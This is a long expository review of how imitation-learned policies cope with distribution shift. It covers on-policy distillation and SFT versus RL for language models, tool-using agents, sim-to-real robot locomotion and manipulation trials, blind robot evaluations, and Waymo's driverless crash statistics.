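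Exposure to the student's own states cannot be the whole explanation. When the teacher takes 60 per cent of the turns, the student has about a 1 per cent chance of taking any given five in a row, but in the test it takes every turn. The other two interactive methods let the student act alone for longer, and both scored lower. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak student left alone soon gets into situations where nothing useful can follow, and that the teacher's turns keep the run productive.

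### When the teacher scores the student's text

On-policy distillation uses the probabilities that both models give to each token the student writes. The token's cost is

log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, the penalty is negative and training makes the token more likely. The student is scored on every token, whereas an ordinary reward is a single score for the whole attempt. But the method requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

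The teacher's feedback becomes less useful later in a student's text. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADWIN*, measured a teacher's predictions on 2,048 texts written by a student. The teacher's branching factor, which would be 4 if its probability were split equally among four next tokens, rose later in the texts. The share of texts in which every token so far had been among the teacher's top choices also collapsed quickly. Liang and colleagues call this a reversed exposure bias, because the teacher has to continue text that it would not have written. They measured only student-written text, so some of the rise in branching factor may come from position in the text and would also appear in the teacher's own writing.

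The method, ADWIN, therefore trains on only the opening of each text. To choose the length, it completes a small sample of texts in the background and compares the direction in which the opening would change the student with the direction for the whole text. It then uses the shortest opening, between 64 and 2,048 tokens, for which the two directions are within 45 degrees. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 40.3 per cent on six sets of mathematics and programming problems, compared with 37.2 per cent after training on whole texts, and used about a quarter of the computation. A fixed opening of 1,024 tokens gave 40.1 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from stopping early rather than from adjusting the length. A fixed opening of 128 tokens was too short and gave 32.8 per cent.

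These problems need only a single written answer. Liang and colleagues expect the method to be less suited to tasks whose decisive part comes near the end, as when a coding agent has to test and submit its repair.

In their results, practising through on-policy distillation also helped more when the student was much smaller than its teacher. When a 4-billion-parameter model learned from versions of itself trained with reinforcement learning, cloning the teacher's texts gave an average of 58.1 per cent and on-policy distillation 59.3. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from a 30-billion-parameter one, the figures were 30.2 and 37.2. This fits the theory of Viano and colleagues, in which interaction helps most when the learner is too small to represent its supervisor.

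Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that practice can also lead a student to keep the wrong policy. In their example, one of two candidate policies is nearly as good as the teacher, except in a state that it seldom visits. The other is bad and visits that state often. A student that starts with the bad policy and compares both on the runs it has collected will keep the bad one, because the good one looks worse on those runs. Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to states that a candidate would rarely reach itself. They also show that a suitable algorithm can learn as efficiently from the teacher's transcripts as from the student's runs, provided that the teacher's behaviour covers everything the student might do. If the student sees only the probability that the teacher assigns to the student's choice, learning from the student's runs can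 take much more data, since the student may never try the teacher's preferred action.

### How far the imitation theory carries over

Tokens are discrete, so a student can reproduce its teacher's choice exactly, and the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions does not apply. The result of Foster and colleagues applies more closely, but it assumes that the teacher is deterministic and that the student can represent its policy. Teachers usually pick tokens partly at random, and a model with 4 billion parameters probably cannot represent everything that one with 30 billion does.

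Mistakes in plain text are often easy to repair. A model that notices a slip in a calculation can write a correction and carry on, using only a few dozen extra tokens, so the recoverability u in the linear bound is small. But the wrong line stays in the text, and Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can cause further errors in models that answer without reasoning first.

A coding agent cannot undo some of its commands. It can edit a file again, but it cannot take back an email or restore the only copy of a deleted file. One such action can ruin the rest of the run, so u can be as large as T, as it is for a car that goes over a cliff. Commands also expose the policy to dynamics shift. Appending a token always has the same effect, but the owner of a website or program can change what a command does at any time.

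### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under new rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks, and researchers have disputed since then which method better prepares a model for external shift. In the first task, the model saw four playing cards and had to combine their values into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. In training it answered with compass points, and in the test it had to answer with "left" and "right". The instructions always stated the current rule. Two other tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

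Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The table shows performance after each change, in per cent. For changed directions, performance is the percentage of single steps that were correct.

| What changed | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
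| Directions, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, streets as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The pattern is consistent, but the individual figures should be read with caution. The percentages for new cities are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests a test of only 18 routes. In the card game, the benefit of reinforcement learning under the new values depended on a checking program that gave feedback on each attempt and let the model try again. The gain was 6.0 points with ten attempts and 0.5 with one. The program was used in evaluation as well as training, so the model still had a form of supervision. Reinforcement learning also failed when the model had already been fine-tuned too much, because the model kept using the old card values.

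Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute such failures to the training data. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training instructions always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". After fine-tuning, the models scored zero when the instructions assigned numbers or other symbols to the moves. But when the instructions asked for numbers and the program still accepted only the old words, the fine-tuned Qwen model solved 93 per cent of the puzzles. It could still play the game, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that never varied in training, much like the robot policies that reached for the soup whatever the command.

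The remedy was to give the moves random names in every training example. Lin and colleagues also added written reasoning to the demonstrations. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Original puzzle | Numbered moves | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Mock version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| Varied names | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
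| Reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| Varied names and reasoning | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 | 0 |

Varying the names solved the problem of new instructions but did not help with harder puzzles, whereas reasoning did. Even the best model failed on most puzzles with a larger grid and two boxes. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less reliable. A second model, from the Llama family, reached only 43 per cent on the original puzzle after reinforcement learning, so the training itself may have gone badly.

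Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to the amount of data as a reason reinforcement learning generalizes better than fine-tuning. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. On 12 sets of questions outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised a model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary fine-tuning scored lower. When fine-tuning used as many attempts as reinforcement learning, about 138,000 including 98,000 wrong ones, it did about as well. Fine-tuning on a mixture of attempts from two models did better still.

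Both papers make a good case that cloning need not produce brittle models. But Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and 90 per cent of Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from such a model. Cloning can evidently pass on much of what a model learns through reinforcement learning, but these experiments do not show whether it could do as well without demonstrations from such a model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons differed in training length and in whether the demonstrations contained reasoning, and that many measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it gained new ones.

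### Unfamiliar environments and tools

Experiments with cards and puzzles change one rule at a time, but an agent in a new workplace may face different tasks, commands and replies all at once. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world.

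The models gained an average of 46 points in the environment where they had trained, but only about 3 in the other four. Some scores fell, with the larger model's score in the shop dropping from 28.6 before any training to 10.3 after training in the grid world. The agents coped much better with harder tasks in a familiar environment than with a new set of commands and replies. After the same model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in several environments gave better results overall.

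Even small gains in a new environment may overstate how well an agent would perform in a completely unfamiliar one. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that many tests of agents use familiar real-world settings, whose rules may have been covered in the model's original training.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the environment the same but changed its tools, which looked up places on a map or did calculations. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning until both did well with the original tools. They then tested both copies with changes that had not occurred in training. Some tools had new names or random codes for names. Others kept a familiar name, but their description now forbade their use or gave a different formula. Some returned an error message or nothing.

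Both agents got worse, in different ways. The fine-tuned one relied on the tool names and call sequences it had seen. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning alone tends to make a small model dependent on the format of its training data. Retraining less of the network may help. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), training only a small addition to the frozen original network consistently beat fine-tuning the whole network.

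The agent trained with reinforcement learning was better at working from the tool descriptions but poor at recognising tasks that the available tools could not solve. Lv and colleagues attribute this weakness to a reward that favours reaching an answer. An agent trained this way has had little reason to learn to abstain, and with real tools it may keep issuing commands when it should stop. For the fine-tuned agent, they propose adding faulty replies and altered names to the training transcripts, so that it sees how to carry on when a tool fails.

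## Trials on physical robots

A policy that moves from a simulator to a real robot often loses its supervisor at the same time as its environment changes. The supervisor may be a program that reads the friction and height of the ground directly from the simulator, and nothing supplies those readings outdoors. Other robots learn from people who steer them by remote control and then hand control to the policy. People usually stay nearby during the test to give commands, reset the scene or press a stop button. A success rate alone does not measure autonomy, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define as the extent to which a robot's work, its recovery from mistakes and its continued operation depend on human assistance.

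### A teacher with more information than its student

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk without cameras. The policy could use only joint angles and the body's tilt and acceleration. Direct reinforcement learning with these inputs failed on rough ground, so the team trained two policies in simulation, one after the other.

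The first policy, the teacher, received privileged information, meaning data that only the simulator can supply. This included the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any push on the body. The teacher learned from rewards for moving in the commanded direction. The second policy, the student, received only a recent history of sensor readings. It walked in the simulator while the teacher labelled every state it reached, as in DAgger. Training minimised

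(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where ā is the teacher's action and a the student's. The teacher's network condenses the privileged information into a short list of numbers, l̄, and the student learns to estimate that list, l, from its sensor history. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) traces the idea to an earlier method called "learning by cheating".

The simulated ground was always rigid, with shapes such as hills and steps, but the real robots walked through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water without further training. On moss, the student averaged 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for an established hand-designed controller. In mud, the speeds were 0.34 and 0.20. These figures overstate the hand-designed controller's performance because they exclude the times when it fell and a person had to set it upright. The student never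 failed in these forest tests.

Indoors, Lee and colleagues drove the robot at a single step 10 times for each step height and counted a trial as a success if both the front and hind legs got over. With a 10-kilogram load, which was nearly a quarter of the robot's weight and had not been used in training, the student could still cross steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the older controller could not cross any.

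Two of the robots also used the student in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in exploring underground spaces. They completed four one-hour missions without a failure of the walking controller. This is impressive but weak statistical evidence of reliability, since a controller that failed in 30 per cent of missions would still complete four in a row about a quarter of the time. The rules also allowed people to direct the robots remotely. The student controlled the robots' steps without its teacher, but a person or a navigation program still set their direction.

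### What the student cannot observe

A student can copy its teacher exactly only if its own sensors reveal what the teacher's decision depended on. Suppose a certain history of joint angles comes before a high step half the time and before flat ground the other half. The teacher receives the ground height and lifts the foot 20 centimetres for the step and 10 for the flat. The student has the same input in both cases, and the squared loss is smallest if it outputs the average,

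a(h) = E[ā ∣ h]

where h is its sensor history. It therefore lifts the foot 15 centimetres, which is too low for a 17-centimetre step and needlessly high for flat ground. More data will not help, as Spencer and colleagues conceded for hidden variables, and neither will labels in the student's own states, because the teacher's labels still depend on something the student cannot sense.

ANYmal adapts to obstacles by touch. On flat ground, its left front foot rose at most 12.9 centimetres. When the foot struck a step 16.8 centimetres high, the student's input changed, and on the next stride the robot lifted the foot as high as 22.5 centimetres. Lee and colleagues had not programmed this reflex. They found that the student's output just after the collision depended strongly on the readings from the impact.

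This works only if the robot survives the first contact. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to, and that its gait is conservative because it has to feel its way. In the linear bound, the recoverability value u is low for a stubbed foot and high for a cliff. Copying the teacher also gives the student few examples of gathering information on purpose, because a teacher that already receives a surface's friction does not need to test the surface before putting weight on it.

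Later teams gave the student better sensors or the teacher different information. In *PA-LOCO* (2024), the student had a depth sensor, so it could detect a step before touching it. In another project, the teacher received data on motor failures, and the student learned to infer them from its own sensors.

### Randomising the simulator

Simulators get friction, weights and motor responses slightly wrong. Domain randomisation deals with this by varying such quantities throughout training. If ξ stands for one setting of them all and p for the distribution from which the designer draws it, training looks for the policy with the best average return:

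max over π of E[V_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p

The designer does not need to know the real value of ξ as long as p covers it. A student with a memory can also adapt within a run, for example by inferring from a slipping foot that friction is low.

Lee and colleagues found that walking on rough ground required the teacher and the sensor history as well as randomisation and an accurate model of the motors. It also required a training course that kept adjusting the terrain so that the policy made good progress between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. The course never included mud, but a foot stuck in mud probably produces joint readings much like those of a foot caught on a step, so the training data may have included inputs similar to those the student received in mud.

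Variation in camera images is harder to cover in simulation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, used a simulator with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds to train a policy that controls a robot arm to put objects in a bowl. With no real images in training, the policy succeeded in only 10.9 per cent of attempts on the real arm. Microsoft describes a way round this, in which a small policy trained in simulation corrects the actions of a larger vision-language-action model whose weights stay fixed. The small policy receives the positions of objects instead of raw images, so differences in appearance matter less. Over five tasks on real robots, average success rose from 42 to 76 per cent.

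A policy can perform excellently in the conditions it trained on and still have no response to an event outside them. Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that their drone Swift, which had learned to race in a simulator refined with measurements from real flights, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But the team had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, after which human pilots could fly on if their drone still worked. Swift's vision system also relied on the track looking as it had when the team collected the training data.

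### Practice in simulation anchored to real demonstrations

Co-training means learning from the target robot's own data together with data from elsewhere, such as simulators, other robots or captioned images. Shi and colleagues used it to combine a few real demonstrations with extensive practice in simulation. For the bowl task, people first steered the real arm through 50 successful runs, and software turned these into 1,000 simulated ones. The policy, based on π0.5, imitated both sets. It then practised in the simulator with the loss

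L = L_RL + β L_real

where L_RL rewards success in simulation, L_real penalises departures from the real demonstrations and β sets the balance between them.

The team tested the policies on the real arm and counted a run as a success only if the robot released the object inside the bowl. The new objects were of kinds that did not appear in the real demonstrations. Every demonstration had begun with the gripper in the same pose, and the new starting poses moved it 5 centimetres and turned it by 30 degrees. The table shows success rates in per cent.

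| Training | Familiar conditions | Unseen objects | Unseen starting poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 71.9 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8 | 31.3 | 55.0 |
| The same, then practice in simulation | 81.3 | 56.3 | 70.0 |

With new objects, the policy trained only by imitation kept about a third of its nominal performance, and the policy that had also practised kept about two thirds. The second policy still needed the real demonstrations. When Shi and colleagues left them out of the practice stage, success under familiar conditions fell from 81 to 40 per cent, although the policy kept improving in the simulator. Without real demonstrations in either stage, success fell to 6 per cent.

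A drawer-opening test separated the effect of practice from that of good data. With 20 real demonstrations, a policy that practised in simulation opened the drawer in 65 per cent of attempts. A policy that instead imitated recordings from a strong simulated policy, with a similar total amount of simulated experience, opened it in 20 per cent. As in the experiments with DAgger, a policy learned more from its own attempts than from a fixed set of recordings.

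The sizes of these gains are uncertain. The familiar bowl task had 64 attempts per method, but the drawer task had only 20. The starting-pose test combined four objects with five poses. If the team tried each combination once, the policy that practised succeeded 14 times out of 20 and plain imitation 8 times, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Shi and colleagues also tested only one trained network per method, so a lucky training run could account for part of the difference. Even with practice, the method succeeded in only 18 per cent of attempts on a task that required pushing the cube of a named colour.

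*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 89 policies to see which kinds of outside data help. Image-and-text data and recordings from other robots improved performance when the environment changed, while extra training on actions converted into discrete codes brought no significant benefit. The study's 2,835 runs on real robots tested how well policies followed instructions and handled long, delicate tasks. Changed environments were tested only in simulation, as part of 58,000 runs, so the result still needs confirmation on real robots.

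### Unfamiliar homes and human corrections

Moving a robot to a new home changes the furniture, objects, lighting and layout all at once. The company Physical Intelligence designed its model π0.5 for this setting. The model learned from several kinds of robot, from web data and from labels that describe the meaning of a scene or task, according to *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 the company tested π0.5 on mobile robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Performance rose with the number of training homes and, at about 100, came close to that of a policy also trained on data from the test rooms.

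This suggests that variety in the training data can replace demonstrations from the place where the robot will be used, at least for the household chores tested. But the company chose the homes and the chores, and it gave credit for partly finished work, so a robot can score well by putting away most of the dishes even if a person has to put away the rest.

Amin and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, kept training π∗0.6 on the robot's own attempts, including its mistakes. A second network learned from the operators' success and failure labels to predict how far the robot was from finishing. The researchers labelled an action as good if it reduced this predicted distance by enough, and they labelled all the operators' corrections as good. The policy learned to produce either kind of action depending on the label it was given, and in use it is always given the "good" label. Poor attempts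 can therefore stay in the data without teaching the robot to repeat them.

On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Both runs are long for robot research. However, the developer reported these results itself, and it tested the robots on the same kinds of work that the corrections came from. The results are therefore better evidence that a supervisor can fix known weaknesses before leaving than that the robot can handle new problems afterwards.

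### Blind trials

People who test their own robot can unintentionally influence the result, for instance by placing a cup where the gripper usually finds it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team therefore hid from its evaluators which policy was running. The evaluators ran all the policies in random order from one arrangement of objects before moving to the next. They restored the arrangement each time by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. A second group re-scored about a quarter of the runs and disagreed about success in 2.3 per cent of those.

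The team compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data with policies trained from scratch on a single task. Both kinds learned the task from the same demonstrations. The team ran each policy 50 times on each real task in each condition, for a total of 1,800 runs. In some conditions the robot worked at a station that did not appear in the task's demonstrations, and in others it handled new objects among clutter.

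Varied training helped overall, both with and without these changes. In simulation, its advantage was clear in 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and in 10 of 16 under shift, so it mattered more when the environment changed. This pattern was less clear in the real trials, where the advantage was significant in two of three tasks under normal conditions and in two of five tests under shift.

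Even 50 runs give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If the policy succeeds in 25 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 64 per cent. With 5 successes in 10 runs, the range is roughly 20 to 80 per cent. A team would need nearly 400 runs of each policy to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

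The choice of conditions matters as much as the number of runs. The team tried many kinds of shift informally and kept those that were easy to set up, avoiding any in which a large share of runs would fail. This is reasonable for comparing policies, because two policies that always fail look the same. But it makes the success rates under shift weak evidence of how often such a robot would fail in a randomly chosen workplace.

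*RoboArena* (2025) gave up control over test conditions to get more variety. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and places, then ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. The project used more than 600 of these comparisons to rank seven policies, and its ranking was more accurate than those from conventional tests at one site. A ranking only compares policies, so the top-ranked one may still fail most of the time.

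Nguyen and colleagues extended this approach in September and October 2026, running 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They tested five vision-language-action models, including π0.5, and three general-purpose AI models that controlled the robots through a software interface. Each policy had to do whatever task the evaluator proposed, with no demonstrations of it.

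None of the eight models succeeded in more than 13 per cent of attempts in any category of task, such as stacking or opening things. The success rate was 30.7 per cent on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 per cent on those rated 9 or 10. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the decline, because a task is likely to seem harder to evaluators who have just seen both robots fail at it. The general-purpose models did slightly better than the specialised ones, making more progress in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265, with the rest tied.

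Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned the five specialised models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, recorded at the test site with the same robot. Each model then had 25 attempts per task. The version of π0.5 for a single research arm succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts, and the version for a two-armed robot in 93.6 per cent. Before this training, π0.5 had ranked last of the five on the research arm. The two tests used different tasks and different starting versions of the model, so the demonstrations don't account for the whole gap. Still, the result fits the theory that coverage matters most, and a robot can seem nearly ready for use or nearly useless depending on whether it was trained on demonstrations of the task in that room.

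Demonstrations at the site did not guarantee success either. On the research arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 placed the marker 22 times but never opened the drawer. On a walking humanoid, all 625 attempts by the five models, across five tasks, failed.

Some of the researchers who worked on *RoboColosseum* also developed MolmoAct2, which did best of the five specialised models in every category of the open test. Hiding the models' names protects against biased scoring, but the organisers still influenced which robots and training data were used. Two of the three robots in the open test relied on datasets from the MolmoAct2 project. The rankings also depended on the sites. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites at random into two halves, the halves agreed on which model was better in about 85 per cent of pairs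 for two of the robots. For the third, a low-cost arm, they agreed in 59 per cent, hardly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Evaluators could also end any run that threatened to damage the robot or the objects, and in the fine-tuned tests such a run counted as a failure. On the two-armed robot, they stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 on the drawer task after one attempt and GR00T N1.7 on the microwave task after nine. The missing attempts scored zero, but that score does not measure the damage a robot might have done if nobody had been there to stop it.

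## Records from driverless cars and other deployed systems

Companies that build driverless taxis first test them with a safety driver at the wheel, then run them with the driver's seat empty. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver on public streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is far more unsupervised operation than in any trial on physical robots.

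A robotaxi's crash record measures how well the whole system works, including the parts that are not learned. Neural networks recognise other road users and predict their movements, but the car also relies on detailed maps, rules that engineers wrote, backup equipment and staff who can advise it remotely. A low crash rate therefore does not show that the networks would be safe on their own, and a failure may come from a written rule rather than a network.

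### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its reports with police records of human drivers in the same areas. It excludes motorway driving from both sets of data, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human count of injury crashes because drivers don't report about 32 per cent of them. The table shows how many crashes average drivers would have had over the distance Waymo's cars drove. The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

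| Outcome | Average drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

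Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's count of 183 injury crashes, the true reduction could be roughly 79 to 85 per cent. The range for serious crashes is wider, about 85 to 99 per cent, because there were only 3. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. They took 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and events that were not crashes of a self-driving car on a public road, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736. They judged that only 22 per cent were crashes that a reasonable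 person would, or might, have reported to the police. The rest were mostly minor bumps.

Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to the company's own figure.

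Both comparisons count all crashes, including those caused by other drivers. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, a difference that could be due to chance. A careful policy has much more control over whether it hits the vehicle in front than whether it is hit from behind, which probably explains why front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement in the table.

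Even 50 million miles is too few to estimate the rates of rarer events precisely. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above the human one, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62 per cent below to 269 per cent above. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 per cent above the human rate, based on only two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had.

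### Which human drivers

The result depends heavily on the choice of human baseline. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its baseline toward the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time and where people crash more often.

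Measured against Waymo's baseline, its cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' figures give a reduction of 76 per cent for injury crashes and only 35 per cent for all reportable crashes. If Waymo's cars drive mainly on the more dangerous streets, an average for the whole area understates their advantage. The correction for unreported crashes matters less, since Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent without it. The cars therefore crash much less than average drivers, but exactly how much less is uncertain.

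Average drivers are also a lenient standard, since they include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a robotaxi safe. Human-driven cars are also older on average, so they lack some recent safety equipment. In an insurance study of 25 million miles cited by Waymo, injury claims were still 90 per cent lower for its cars than for newer human-driven cars, from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Nobody has a good count of the miles that sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate cannot yet be used for comparison. The published figures do not measure regret as imitation theory defines it, because the average motorist did not train the policy.

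Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California are without a passenger. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and 81 per cent of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent for occupied ones. Empty cars lower the injury rate, but they cannot explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes.

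The mix of roads is harder to correct for. About 48 per cent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8 per cent of the human crashes, although the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not calculate separate crash rates for slow and fast roads. But 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones, so its cars do not seem to have avoided driving in the dark.

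### Shifts that the operator avoids

A robotaxi company largely chooses which disturbances its cars will face, whereas in a robot benchmark the experimenter imposes them. Engineers call the conditions in which the cars may drive the operational design domain, and define it by factors such as location, road type and weather. Waymo first maps the streets, then tests with safety drivers, and removes the drivers once it judges the cars ready. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the data come only from urban roads mapped in advance.

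This selection is sensible for a taxi service because it keeps the density ratio low, but it also means that the crash record mostly covers mild shift. Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities in its comparison has much snow, so the record contains no evidence of how the cars would perform in snow. The record also excludes the streets and storms that the company judged too difficult. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in new locations or for other companies.

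The cars continued to crash less often than human drivers after a large expansion. An earlier study by Teoh and Kidd found that the Google cars crashed 64 per cent less often than human drivers. For Waymo's driverless cars, on many more streets in several cities, the figure was 68 per cent. But the company kept changing the software as it expanded, and its published rates combine all versions. The results therefore reflect a process of testing, release and repair, in which the company could use the failures of each version to improve the next, rather than a fixed policy that meets new conditions with no further training.

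### Does removing the driver raise the crash rate?

The published comparisons are between driverless cars and human drivers, not between the same cars with and without a safety driver. Teoh and colleagues' sample includes 211 crashes with only a supervising driver in the vehicle, but Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate how the crash rate changed after it removed the safety drivers.

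The Google cars behind the 64 per cent figure still had safety drivers. The later driverless cars did about as well, so better technology seems at least to have made up for the missing driver. But the two studies are almost a decade apart and used somewhat different rules for which crashes to count.

Tesla's taxi service could in principle allow a better comparison. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car to monitor the trip. In January 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in a few cars without a monitor, while others still had one. If both groups used the same software on the same streets, the difference between their crash rates would measure the effect of removing the monitor. However, Tesla chose which cars would run without a monitor and could reserve them for easier trips.

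A fair comparison would also require a lot of driving. Suppose monitored cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles, as Waymo's driverless cars did, and removing the monitor doubled that rate. Each group would need to drive nearly 20 million miles for a good chance of detecting the difference. Outsiders would need the mileage of both groups, but Teoh and colleagues note that the United States has no national requirement to report it, and that companies other than Waymo release few figures or none. Companies may also redact the federal crash descriptions.

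A person at the wheel of a driverless car may not be supervising it. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars still receive some human help after the safety driver leaves. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of "fleet response" agents who respond to queries from the car in particular situations. If cones block a lane, for example, the car might send its camera images to an agent, who tells it whether it may go around them. The agent supplies information while the car's software continues to drive, unlike in remote operation, where a person steers and brakes from a distance.

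Federal records do not distinguish between these two arrangements, and companies have filled in the forms differently. Teoh and colleagues found that every crash report listing no operator came from Waymo, although Waymo also uses remote assistance. Every report listing only a remote operator came from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. Waymo says that an independent audit found its cars autonomous by the industry's standards. That is a reasonable use of "autonomous", but it does not show how often the cars request help or what they would have done without a response.

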